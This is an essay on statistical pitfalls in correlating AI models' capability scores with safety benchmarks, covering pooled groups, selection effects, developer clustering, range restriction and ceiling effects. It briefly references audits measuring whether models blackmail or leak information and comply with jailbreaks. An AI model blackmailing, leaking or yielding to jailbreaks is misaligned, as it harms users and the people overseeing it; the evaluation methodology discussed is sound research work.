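Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally "does not change markedly" for base models. That holds for the first three rows but not the rest. Three benchmarks change sign, and IFEval moves from well below the study's 40% cutoff to well above it. With fewer than thirty models in each group, chance could account for part of these gaps. The team also built a separate capability score for each group, so the columns differ in how they weight the capability tests as well as in which models they include.

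A plausible explanation for the jailbreak result is that developers have not yet trained base models to refuse. A weak base model probably gets a good safety score by accident, because its output is too incoherent to help with a crime, while a strong one continues the harmful text competently. Chat models have had some refusal training, and the amount varies by developer, so capability should predict their safety scores much less well. The figures for harmful requests without a jailbreak, −65.5% for base models and −18.2% for chat models, fit this account.

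Pooling the two groups would have produced a correlation that describes neither very well, even if the groups differed on only one of the two scores. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of models from each group, and refusal training leaves capability alone but raises jailbreak safety by two standard deviations. The groups then have the same mean capability, so the between-group covariance is zero. But the gap in safety doubles the variance of the safety score, which weakens the correlation. If we treat the two published jailbreak figures as ordinary correlations, their average is −0.55, and the pooled value is −0.55 / √2 = −0.39.

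Both groups also leave out closed models, which developers offer only through an interface. Ren and colleagues excluded them because some tests require the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, and some evaluation software did not support closed models. In a side analysis with ten of the twelve capability tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored clearly above every open chat model in the study. The published correlations therefore describe only open models, from a Qwen-1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion. Applying these correlations to the strongest models of the time meant extrapolating beyond the sample.

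### A correlation that reverses in a selected subset

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the AI platform Hugging Face scored models on the same six benchmarks, including MATH and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short stories. Across all 4,576 models, MATH and MuSR scores have a rank correlation of about +0.5. Among the 188 models with public scores on each subtask, the correlation is −0.635, with a 95% interval from −0.714 to −0.540. Well-known models are over-represented in this smaller set.

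MATH and MuSR are both capability tests, but the same problem can arise between a capability score and a safety benchmark. The reversal also affects the capability score itself. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised tests correlate at ρ, no weighted average of them with positive weights can correlate with both at more than √((1 + ρ) / 2). On the full leaderboard, that limit is about 0.87, so averaging MATH and MuSR gives a reasonable summary of both. In the set of 188, the limit is 0.42, so the average is not a reasonable summary of either test.

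In their introduction, Sha and Zhao call this a Simpson's paradox driven by model size, but their own adjustments for size only partly support that. Among the 188 models, controlling for parameter count only changes the correlation from −0.635 to −0.625. On the full leaderboard, the correlation falls to +0.32 across the 3,502 models whose size they could extract. Size seems to explain some of the positive correlation on the full leaderboard, but not why the correlation is negative in the smaller set. They acknowledge later in the paper that selection or styles of training may also contribute.

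It is also not a clear case of Simpson's paradox, which would require the full leaderboard to divide into groups that each have a negative correlation. Sha and Zhao find negative correlations within size bands (−0.682 for 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.298 for 50 larger models), but all of these models come from the selected 188.

Selection alone can reverse a correlation. If 4,576 models have two normally distributed scores that correlate at +0.5, the correlation among the 188 models with the highest combined score is about −0.4. A model that is mediocre on one test is selected only if it is excellent on the other, so the selected models appear to trade one skill against the other. Sha and Zhao did not select models by score, so this may not be what happened here. But models often become well known because of strong results, so a panel of well-known models could easily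 have this problem.

Some correlations hold when the sample changes. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) and MMLU-Pro correlate at between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subpopulations that Sha and Zhao tested, including single model families and size bands. But although all fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlate positively on the full leaderboard, six have clearly negative correlations among the 188 models. A researcher with only one panel cannot tell whether a pair's correlation would hold in a different sample.

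### A large gap between open and proprietary models

*OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models interpret figures from cell biology papers. Eleven models answered the same questions in two formats, multiple choice and open answers that another AI model graded from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the models' scores in the two formats is 0.964. Li and colleagues note that the gap between proprietary and open models contributes strongly to this correlation, and that the ordinary correlation among the four proprietary models is only 0.208.

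Their table of average scores has enough detail to apply the formula. The ordinary correlation across all eleven models is 0.94. The proprietary models average 49.6% on multiple choice and 3.06 on open answers, compared with 28.1% and 2.18 for the seven open models. This gap accounts for about 86% of the total covariance, and differences among the open models account for nearly all of the rest.

The gap does not create the correlation, since multiple-choice and open-answer scores correlate at about 0.955 among the seven open models alone (though one of these is a fine-tuned version of another). It is less clear whether multiple-choice scores can also rank proprietary models, and four models are too few to settle that. The correlation among those four is 0.208, but it rises to 0.82 without GPT-5.6-luna, which has the lowest multiple-choice score of the four and the second-highest open-answer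 score. The 0.208 is therefore very weak evidence that the formats disagree among proprietary models, but the pooled correlation of 0.94 is hardly better evidence that they agree.

### What happened when the audit added models

Wang and colleagues correlated their capability score with misalignment safety (avoiding blackmail and leaks). The correlation was negative on the original panel, so more capable models tended to behave worse. The researchers then added models in two stages and recomputed the correlation, standardising capability across the enlarged panel.

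| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First addition | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second addition | 13 | +0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Everything pooled | 40 | −0.16 |

Someone who saw only the original panel might have concluded that capability makes agents less trustworthy, while data from the added models alone suggest almost no relation. The pooled correlation is close to the average of the old and new correlations weighted by number of models, which is about −0.20. So pooling mostly averages two different relations here, and the difference in means between old and new models seems to contribute little.

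The change may still be due to chance. Wang and colleagues estimate the difference between the original and pooled correlations at +0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78. Before the second stage, they correctly predicted that the pooled correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25. They also predicted that its interval would exclude the original estimate of −0.44, but the interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, includes it. The pooled panel also contains the 21 models that prompted the question, so it is not an independent test.

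Wang and colleagues checked whether a different mix of developers could explain the change. They repeatedly drew 21 models from the enlarged panel, matching the number from each developer in the original panel. The median correlation in these draws was −0.17, almost the same as for all 40 models, so the mix of developers alone does not explain the change. A difference between generations of models would fit the figures, but Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown one.

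In the audit, the correlation between jailbreak safety and capability also rose, from +0.08 on 21 models to +0.34 on 41. The interval for that change, from −0.14 to +0.69, also includes zero. The safest reading is that the audit's data do not establish a stable sign for either relation, although a paper based on the first 21 models could easily have reported one.

### Release dates as a source of correlation

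Models improve so quickly that almost any sample of them splits into groups by release date. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that "models separated by years differ on almost any task", so benchmarks with scores from models released over a long period tend to correlate strongly even if they measure quite different things.

A few years of general progress can produce a correlation of 0.8 between two scores that are uncorrelated among models of the same age. Suppose half the models in a sample come from one year and half from a later year, and the two scores are uncorrelated within each year. If the later models are d within-year standard deviations ahead on both scores, the pooled correlation is d² / (4 + d²), which is 0.2 when d is 1, 0.5 when d is 2 and 0.8 when d is 4.

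Epoch AI gives two examples from its own data. Results on Time Horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task AI models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so benchmarks can differ more in how they rank them. If Time Horizons correlates more strongly with other benchmarks than Fiction.liveBench does, its wider range of models may be part of the reason. The problem is worse when few models have been tested, because a handful of very old and very new ones then largely determine the result.

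Safety benchmark scores can become correlated with capability in this way. If developers improve their safety training in the same years that they make models more capable, newer models will score higher on both, even if neither improvement causes the other. A researcher can check this by computing the correlation separately for each release year. Another option is to adjust for release date, but this also removes real capability gains that came with time, so the result only describes the correlation among models of similar age.

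### When a wide panel is the right choice

A panel that covers several years and a wide range of model sizes can still show how safety scores have changed as models became more capable. That suits Ren and colleagues' interest in which safety problems ordinary AI development would solve. Leaving out the small models would remove much of the evidence. It would also narrow the range of capability, which tends to weaken a correlation for reasons unrelated to safety.

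A developer choosing between five current chat models wants to know whether the more capable of the five are also safer. All five are recent and fairly capable, so the difference between 2019 and 2025 models is irrelevant, and the developer may learn very little from a correlation pooled across the whole history of models.

Sha and Zhao give similar advice for MATH and MuSR. Someone considering a move from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one can expect both scores to rise. When comparing models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, they should look at both scores, because a model that scores higher on one may score lower on the other. The advice for this middle range rests on the selected set of 188 models, so its reliability depends on how closely the candidates match that set.

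Their data also suggest that a single capability score describes the best models less well than it describes the whole leaderboard. They sorted the 4,576 models by average score, moved a window of 500 models along the list, and calculated an effective number of dimensions in each window. This number is 1 if all six benchmarks rank the models identically and 6 if the benchmarks are unrelated. It was 1.7 for the whole leaderboard, but 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 among fairly strong ones and 2.52 among the strongest. Sorting by average score affects the correlations inside each window, so the exact values need some caution, but the six benchmarks clearly agree more closely at some levels than at others.

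Another weakness of wide panels is that the sample size for the between-group part of a correlation is the number of groups, however many models each group contains. A panel of 50 models from one year and 50 from another gives only one comparison between years, and anything else that changed between those years could explain a difference in scores between them.

### Stating the population and reporting by group

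A capability correlation is easier to interpret if the researcher defines the target population before choosing models. "Chat models released in the past twelve months that a company can use through a public interface" is specific enough for a reader to check whether the sample fits, while "large language models" is too vague. The definition should also specify whether base models, old versions and small models are included.

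Some models will drop out of the sample because they cannot complete a test, and they are rarely a random selection. In the agent-safety audit, two models had scores for capability and jailbreak safety but no usable result on AgentHarm. Across the other 19, AgentHarm safety correlated with jailbreak safety at +0.72 after adjustment for capability. Wang and colleagues then recalculated this correlation for every combination of AgentHarm scores the two missing models could have had, in steps of 0.01. The estimate stayed between +0.46 and +0.78, so including the missing models could not have reversed its sign, but could have made it much weaker. This method works well when only a few models are missing.

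The researcher should also choose the groups in advance, because a panel can be split in many ways and one split will probably show a striking reversal by chance. Models can sensibly be grouped by release year, developer, base or chat training, and open or closed access. For each group, the researcher should report the number of models, the mean scores and the correlation, next to the pooled result. The capability score should be on the same scale for all groups so that their means can be compared.

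When the groups are too small for separate correlations, the researcher can subtract each group's mean from its models' scores and correlate what is left across the whole panel. This removes the differences between group means but still uses every model. In the virtual-cell data, it lowers the correlation between the two formats from 0.94 to 0.68. The method assumes that the relation is similar in every group, so it would hide a case like BBQ, where the correlation has opposite signs for base and chat models.

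Weighting can correct a panel that has the right groups in the wrong proportions. In the earlier example with +0.6 inside each group, a panel split evenly between the groups gives −0.20. If the second group makes up a tenth of the models people use, the researcher can weight the groups nine to one and get +0.18. Weighting cannot correct for a group that the panel leaves out, such as the closed models in the Safetywashing study.

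## Shared developers and training recipes

Developers tend to release models in batches. The 26 chat models behind the main results of Ren and colleagues come from only eight developers. The panel includes all eight sizes of the Qwen1.5 chat model, five models from Meta, three each from Mistral and the Falcon team, two each from Google, DeepSeek and the Yi team, and one from Databricks.

Shared developers and training recipes cause two problems. The first is dependence. Sibling models resemble each other, so 26 of them provide less information than 26 unrelated models would. This makes an estimate less certain than it looks, though researchers can reduce the problem by adding models from other developers. The second is confounding, which biases the estimate. A developer's training recipe can affect both the capability score and the target score, creating a correlation that capability itself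 did not produce. This bias can remain no matter how many models researchers add.

### How many independent models a panel is worth

The simplest case of dependence is a duplicate. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, correlated 28 models' forecasting accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two of the 28, mistral-large-2411 and mistral-large-latest, were the same model under two names, and two versions of Grok 4 Fast differed only in a reasoning setting. A second copy of a model adds almost no information, but the usual formulas count it as a new observation. Most models that share a developer or training recipe are less similar than duplicates but more similar than unrelated models.

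Economists handle this with the Moulton factor, which gives the amount by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimated slope:

variance factor = 1 + (Σm²/n − 1) · ICCx · ICCe

Here n is the number of models, m is the number of models in a family, and the sum runs over all families. ICC stands for intraclass correlation, the correlation between two randomly chosen members of the same family. It is 0 if models in the same family are no more alike than models from different families, and 1 if they are identical. ICCx is the intraclass correlation of the capability scores, and ICCe is that of the residuals, the part of each target score that capability does not predict. Dividing n by the factor gives an effective number of models. The formula applies to the slope of a straight line, so it is only a guide for rank correlations.

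The two similarities are multiplied because siblings distort a slope only if they are alike in both respects. If one developer's models are all unusually safe but range from very weak to very strong, their shared safety raises both ends of the line by about the same amount, so the slope hardly changes. If the models are also all strong, they raise only the high-capability end, which changes the slope.

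The term Σm²/n is the average family size, taken over models rather than over families. For the 26 chat models, it is (64 + 25 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 26 = 120/26 ≈ 4.6. If both intraclass correlations are 0.5, the factor is 1 + 3.6 × 0.25 ≈ 1.9, and the 26 models provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

| Similarity of capability scores (ICCx) | Similarity of residuals (ICCe) | Variance factor | Effective number of models |
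|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 1.0 | 26 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 6 |

The study's appendix lists every model's capability score, so anyone can check ICCx. An analysis of variance on those scores gives an ICCx of about 0.15, which makes 20 a better estimate than 14 if ICCe is near 0.5. ICCx is low because several developers released models of very different sizes. The Qwen1.5 chat models score from −7.56 to 2.46, which covers most of the panel's range. ICCe is harder to determine because it has to be estimated separately for each target benchmark.

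The loss of information hardly matters for ETHICS, whose correlation with capability is 0.82. It matters more for benchmarks near the study's cutoff for a low correlation. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 is two standard errors from zero, but with 14 it is about 1.4.

The Moulton factor also doesn't account for the confounding of model family with capability in this panel. Four of the six least capable chat models are Qwen1.5 models, so any quirk of the small Qwen models will look like an effect of low capability.

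Siblings also tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores have correlated errors. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this in five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen2.5 model. Across all MMLU and GSM8K questions, right and wrong answers correlated at 0.90 between versions, but the sampling errors in the average of the two benchmark scores correlated at only 0.46. The second correlation is lower because the versions agreed much less on GSM8K (0.40) than on MMLU (0.94), and GSM8K has far fewer questions, so it accounts for 91% of the sampling variance in the average.

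When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the 0.46 figure rose to 0.92. None of these figures can be used as an ICC in the Moulton factor, because they measure agreement over test questions rather than similarity within a panel of models. They do show that no single number describes how similar sibling models are.

### When a training recipe affects both scores

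A developer's training recipe can confound the relationship between capability and safety scores because it affects both. Suppose wealthier developers buy better training data, which makes their models more capable, and also pay for more safety training, which makes the models refuse more harmful requests. Capability and safety will then correlate across developers, even if making a model more capable with the same safety training would do nothing for its safety.

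Capability can also affect a safety score through the training recipe. A developer may give its strongest models the most safety training because they could do the most damage. More capable models then end up safer, but only because the developer responds to their capability.

Adjusting for the recipe removes a bias if the recipe is a common cause, but it removes part of the effect of capability if the recipe is a route for that effect. A forecast of whether models will get safer under developers' normal practices should include that part, while a test of whether a benchmark simply measures skill should exclude it. Both paths produce the same pattern of scores, so researchers can't use a correlation to distinguish them. They need to know how developers decide which models get which training, and developers publish little about that.

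If developers differ in safety training but not in average capability, their recipes can also weaken a correlation, as in the earlier example of base and chat models.

### What the audit found inside and between developers

Wang and colleagues had at least four models from each of six developers in their enlarged panel, so they could correlate capability with safety within each developer's models.

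| Developer | Models | Jailbreak safety | Misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Qwen | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | +0.26 | −0.14 |

Four models are far too few to conclude that capability improves safety at OpenAI and Anthropic and harms it at Mistral. If capability and safety were unrelated, a rank correlation on four models would still have a standard deviation of 0.58, and a perfect reversal like Mistral's would occur about once in 24 tries. The two averages are only a little more informative, with standard errors of roughly 0.2.

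The averages are close to the correlations on the whole enlarged panel, which were −0.16 for misalignment safety and +0.34 for jailbreak safety. So there is little sign that differences between developers produced the pooled correlations.

Developers seem to differ in safety among models of similar capability. Three models with capability scores of about 0.8 had misalignment safety scores of 0.99 (OpenAI's o3-mini), 0.70 (xAI's Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3). To measure this across the panel, Wang and colleagues took the seven developers with at least three models, removed the part of each safety rank that capability predicted, and calculated how much of the remaining variation was between developers.

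The raw shares were 51% for misalignment safety and 67% for jailbreak safety. Sorting 33 models into seven groups at random would put about 19% of the variation between groups, so some of each share is expected by chance. After correction for the number of groups, the effect sizes were 0.34 and 0.57. Leaving out one developer at a time gave ranges of 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment safety and 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreak safety.

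These effect sizes also give a rough estimate of ICCe and suggest that the assumed value of 0.5 is reasonable for this kind of safety test. They do not show that safety training caused the differences, because the capability score covers only knowledge tests and developers may also differ in agent skills that it misses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to give a p-value for the developer effects.

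### Training on data that resembles the test

A developer whose training recipe includes thousands of exam-style multiple-choice questions will probably raise a model's MMLU score by more than its general knowledge improves, even if none of the questions come from MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named this "training on the test task" in 2024, distinguished it from cheating with leaked test questions, and argued that it confounds comparisons between models.

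Safety tests have the same weakness. The three templates in the audit's jailbreak test come from a 2023 paper, so any developer could have trained its models to refuse requests in that form.

The effect on a capability correlation depends on which scores the training raises. If half the models in a panel get test-like training that raises both their capability and safety scores, the two scores will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, just as they do when newer models score higher on both. If the training raises only the capability scores, it weakens a real correlation. A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.54 if the training raises those scores by one standard deviation, and to 0.42 if it raises them by two.

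Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them, so that no model has an advantage from earlier practice. This suits capability tests on open models. It suits safety tests much less, because extra fine-tuning could change the refusal behaviour that the researcher wants to measure. Fine-tuning is also often impossible with closed models.

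Developers can also bias benchmark scores by choosing which model to release. According to Yang and Chen, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where users vote between answers, then released the best one. If 27 variants are equally good and their sampling errors are independent, the top score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Variants of one model share errors, which reduces the excess to about 1.5 standard errors if the errors correlate at 0.46 and about 0.6 if they correlate at 0.92. This distortion is minor in a panel with a wide range of capability, but it could easily reorder close competitors, especially if only some of their developers select this way.

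### One association with two measures of uncertainty

The choice of unit matters for the audit's strongest result, a correlation of +0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and jailbreak safety across 19 models, after adjustment for capability. Wang and colleagues shuffled the capability-adjusted jailbreak scores among the models 99,999 times and rarely found a correlation this strong (p = 0.0005). The shuffling treats every model as a separate case, but the 19 models come from eight developers, and OpenAI made six of them.

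The team therefore also ran a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole developers instead of single models. Each round draws eight developers at random, with replacement, from the eight in the panel and recomputes the correlation on all their models. The middle 95% of the results ran from +0.17 to +0.97. The estimate is still +0.72, but the association in a wider population of developers could be anything from weak to nearly perfect.

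Even that interval is calculated without the two models that have no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm safety, the interval would be based on nine developers and run from −0.22 to +0.90.

Both tests score harmful compliance, so a model with strong refusal training should do well on both. The correlation between their scores is decent evidence that the tests measure something similar, but it provides very little evidence about safety in general. Wang and colleagues make the same point.

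Both tests also use OpenAI models as graders, which could affect the correlation because nearly a third of the models in the panel come from OpenAI. But the correlation only fell to +0.67 when the team replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate graded by Google's Gemini.

### Cluster bootstraps with few developers

A cluster bootstrap needs many clusters because it treats the developers in the panel as representative of all developers, and eight is too few. Each resample has a 34% chance of omitting OpenAI and a 26% chance of including it at least twice, so the interval depends heavily on how often one large developer is drawn. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their interval as a summary of this panel, not a calibrated test.

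Resampling developers does not guarantee a wider interval than resampling models. On 20 models from nine developers, the audit compared capability's correlation with task success (+0.60) and its correlation with misalignment safety (−0.41). The interval for the difference between the two was −1.48 to −0.49 when the team resampled models, and −1.49 to −0.59 when it resampled developers. Resampling developers can correctly give a narrower interval, for example when models from the same developer differ widely in capability. With only nine developers, the interval could also be too narrow, and it is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

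A common adjustment is to base the interval on a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of clusters. With eight developers, the interval then extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. This helps somewhat, but data from more developers would help much more.

### Dropping developers and thinning families

Leaving out one developer at a time is easier and often more revealing. In the audit's exploratory component analysis, AgentHarm safety pointed in the opposite direction from the other four measures. This pattern held in 17 of 18 runs that each dropped one model, but not when the team dropped all of Meta's models together. Dropping only single models can miss this kind of dependence because the developer's other models stay in the panel.

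The test identifies influential developers, but it doesn't give an interval or correct any bias. If every developer gives its stronger models more safety training, the correlation will remain no matter which developer is omitted.

Merrill and colleagues applied several of these checks to the same panel. In their benchmark, models forecast the course of simulated strategy games, giving a range of outcomes rather than a single number for each forecast. On the longest forecasts, the more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.42. The capability correlation works the same way here as it does for a safety benchmark, although this isn't one.

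| Models included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 28 | −0.42 |
| One developer left out at a time | 18 to 27 | −0.35 to −0.53 |
| Most capable model from each release group | 16 | −0.68 |
| Least capable model from each release group | 16 | −0.55 |
| Random model from each release group, median of 10,000 draws | 16 | −0.61 |
| Most capable model from each developer | 7 | −0.54 |

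A release group contains close variants, such as GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. All 10,000 random draws gave a negative correlation, so these near-duplicates did not cause it and may have weakened it.

Thinning a panel like this directly addresses dependence between close variants. However, it discards data and requires an arbitrary choice of which model to keep, though random draws largely solve the second problem. Keeping only one model per developer is more drastic. The resulting correlation of −0.54 is stronger than the one on the full panel, but with seven models its p-value is 0.22.

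### Comparisons within developers

Family fixed effects remove confounding from stable differences between developers by subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores. When Merrill and colleagues tried this on the four types of question where declines are common, the correlation went from −0.51 to −0.76. Differences between developers had apparently weakened the correlation, whereas the usual worry is that confounding exaggerates it.

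Fixed effects lose a lot of information in a small panel. A developer with only one model contributes nothing to the estimate, because that model's scores equal the developer's averages. Each developer's average also uses up one independent piece of information, so 28 models from seven developers leave 21, and the 26 chat models in the Safetywashing study would leave 18. If a developer's general approach to safety is part of how capability affects the target, fixed effects also remove that part of the effect.

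Comparisons within one developer also don't hold the training recipe constant. Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 within OpenAI's ten models, and they argue that post-training stays roughly fixed within a developer. That is hard to accept for a group that runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and includes several models trained for extended reasoning. OpenAI changed its methods a great deal over that period while its models also became more capable, so a comparison within one developer can still mix the effects of capability, release date and recipe.

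Comparing different sizes within a single release gives much better control. Merrill and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They asked all four models to forecast 100 simulated epidemics that grow quickly and then collapse. Greater size and instruction tuning each made the longest forecasts worse, and the effects reinforced each other. Instruction tuning raised the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It caused no such increase on any of a set of series that grew steadily without a collapse.

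The four-way comparison separates size from later training, which the 28-model panel can't do. But it includes only two sizes from one developer, and "instruction tuning" combines everything Meta did to the base model.

Researchers can use the same design for safety benchmarks. The Safetywashing study tested all eight sizes of Qwen1.5 in both base and chat versions, so its data could show how safety scores change with size under one recipe, before and after chat training. The results might not hold for other developers' models, and they would only cover capability that comes from size. Better training data can also make a model more capable, and could affect safety differently.

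### Multilevel models and family trees

Linguists have faced the same difficulty for much longer. Languages are not independent observations, because they inherit features from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. Anthropologists and linguists call this Galton's problem. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) works through solutions that could be applied to models and developers.

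A multilevel model splits each score into a part shared by the whole family and a part specific to the individual:

score = overall mean + family part + individual part

A bivariate random-effects analysis splits both scores into a part shared by the model family and a part specific to each model. It then estimates one correlation between the family parts and another between the individual parts. Unlike fixed effects, which use only differences within families, it uses the evidence from both levels.

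Jäger tests an earlier claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds, using data from 1,182 languages. Treating the languages as independent gives a correlation of 0.39, with a narrow interval from 0.34 to 0.44. The multilevel model gives 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. So languages tend to have more sounds if they belong to a family of widely spoken languages, but not if they merely have more speakers than their relatives. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably tied to geography and history, produces the correlation.

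If a capability correlation disappeared among models from the same developer, that would suggest that developers' resources or training recipes explain it. This inference would be weaker than Jäger's, because the correlation can also disappear when a developer's models are very similar in capability or their scores are noisy.

Multilevel models need a lot of data. In Jäger's other example, 422 languages were enough to establish that the use of prefixes and the use of prepositions are correlated across language families. Within families, the estimated correlation was 0.50, but its interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, which is too wide to tell us much. In a panel with eight developers, the developer-level correlation rests on eight points, and in the Safetywashing study one of those points is a single model.

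Jäger gets further with a family tree, a method that biologists use for related species. A plain multilevel model treats all members of a family as equally close, although Spanish is much closer to Portuguese than to Greek. The tree model lets the expected similarity fade with distance:

covariance of i and j = (σ²/2λ) · e^(−λt)

Here t is the length of the path between languages i and j on the tree, σ sets the amount of random change, and λ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With this model, the correlation within families for prefixes and prepositions became 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. For speakers and sounds, it stayed near zero.

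For AI models, a tree would place the Llama 2 chat models close together, Llama 3 further away and Qwen on another branch. The tree need not be perfect. Jäger's tree puts Greek next to Germanic, which is probably wrong, but it still fits the data far better than family labels alone. Developers of open models often name the base model they started from, so researchers can build a good part of the tree from that information. For closed models, researchers would have to guess from names and release dates.

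A tree still leaves out borrowing between branches. Jäger's models do not cover contact between neighbouring languages, and the equivalent in AI is training a model on another developer's outputs. The trained model may pick up the other model's refusals and mistakes. Leaving out one developer at a time or resampling developers would also miss this, because both methods treat developers as independent.

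## Saturated benchmarks and narrow ranges of scores

If a researcher computes a capability correlation on 26 chat models and then on only the ten most capable, the second correlation will usually be lower, even if capability affects the target benchmark in the same way in both groups. This effect, called range restriction, occurs because the ten models differ less in capability. Capability therefore accounts for less of the difference between their target scores, while everything else that affects those scores varies as much as before.

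### How the spread of scores changes a correlation

Suppose target scores rise with capability along a straight line, and each model lies some random distance above or below it. If capability and target scores each have a standard deviation of 1 in the full panel and correlate at r, the line has a slope of r. The line accounts for r² of the variance in target scores, and the scatter around it accounts for the remaining 1 − r².

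Now keep only the models in a narrower band of capability, where the standard deviation is u instead of 1. The slope and the scatter stay the same, but the line now contributes only r²u² to the variance. A correlation is the slope multiplied by the capability standard deviation and divided by the target standard deviation, so the new one is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.4, the formula gives 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47. It also covers panels with a wider spread of capability than the original, where u is above 1. If the spread doubles, a correlation of 0.4 rises to 0.8 / 1.22 = 0.66.

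| Correlation in the full panel | Spread falls to 0.7 | Spread falls to 0.4 | Spread falls to 0.2 | Spread doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

A value of 0.4 for u is realistic. The capability scores that Ren and colleagues list have a standard deviation of 2.97 across all 26 chat models and 1.23 across the ten highest-scoring ones, so u is 0.41. ETHICS correlates with capability at 0.82 on the full panel, and the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.5 among those ten models. Removing a single model, the smallest Qwen1.5, also lowers the full panel's standard deviation from 2.97 to 2.61.

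Both correlations are correct for their own panels. The slope is the same in both, so a model one point more capable than another has the same expected advantage on the target in either panel. Anyone who compares correlations from two studies without comparing the panels' spreads may mistake a difference between panels for a difference between benchmarks.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes a straight-line relation, equal scatter at every level of capability, and a panel whose models differ from the wider population only because they were selected on capability. The last assumption often fails because researchers tend to pick models that are popular or easy to run. Selecting models on a combination of scores can even reverse the sign of a correlation, and the formula cannot correct this because it never changes the sign. The formula also applies to Pearson correlations, so it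 is only a guide for Spearman's.

The formula can predict the correlation in a wider panel only if the line continues beyond the models tested. For example, GPT-4o scored well above all the open models in the Safetywashing study, so those models provide no evidence about the slope or the scatter at its level.

A ceiling on scores breaks the first two assumptions, linearity and constant scatter. No model can score above 100%, so the line flattens as models approach the maximum, and the scatter shrinks because scores can't vary beyond that limit. The spread of target scores also shrinks, even though the panel still includes the same models.

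Suppose capability and safety have a bell-shaped distribution in a large panel and correlate at 0.8. If the safety test is so easy that half the models get the maximum score, the ordinary correlation falls to 0.69, and if 80% do, it falls to 0.52. A researcher who mistook the 80% case for range restriction and applied the formula that corrects for it would get 0.90, well above the true 0.8.

### Ties

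Rank correlations avoid part of this problem because they ignore how far apart the scores are. Ties still distort them, as does noise that reorders models with nearly equal scores.

Tied models each get the average of the ranks they cover. If 11 of 22 models score 100%, they cover ranks 12 to 22, so each gets rank 17. Capability still ranks those 11 models from first to last, so even a perfectly consistent relation cannot reach ρ = 1. With k of n models tied at the top and no other ties, the maximum is

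√(1 − (k³ − k) / (n³ − n))

With 11 of 22 models tied, the maximum possible correlation is 0.94. It falls to 0.67 with 18 ties and 0.50 with 20. The cap is therefore mild until most of the models reach the ceiling, but ties remove information before then. With 11 ties, the data can't be used to rank the 11 safest models against each other, and the correlation depends on how the other 11 compare with one another and with the tied group.

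Ties also invalidate the shortcut formula for Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). With 20 of 22 models tied, it gives 0.62 for a perfectly consistent relation instead of 0.50. Most statistical software avoids this error by giving tied models their average rank and computing an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

### Why noise matters more in a narrow panel

A model's benchmark score would change somewhat with a different draw of questions or a second run. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences instead of this noise. Noise weakens a correlation by a known factor:

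observed r = true r × √(reliability of capability score × reliability of target score)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the observed correlation is 0.76. If one reliability drops to 0.69, the observed correlation is 0.65.

Reliability depends on the panel as well as the test. Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.95, so noise makes up 5% of its variance. If the observed spread shrinks to 0.4 of its former size, the variance shrinks to 0.16. The noise is still 0.05, which is now 31% of the total, and reliability falls to 0.69. The general formula is

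new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) / u²

This is partly the same loss that the range-restriction formula describes, because the scatter around the line already includes noise in the target scores. Someone who uses the formula to go from an observed correlation of 0.8 to 0.47 should not reduce the result again for noise.

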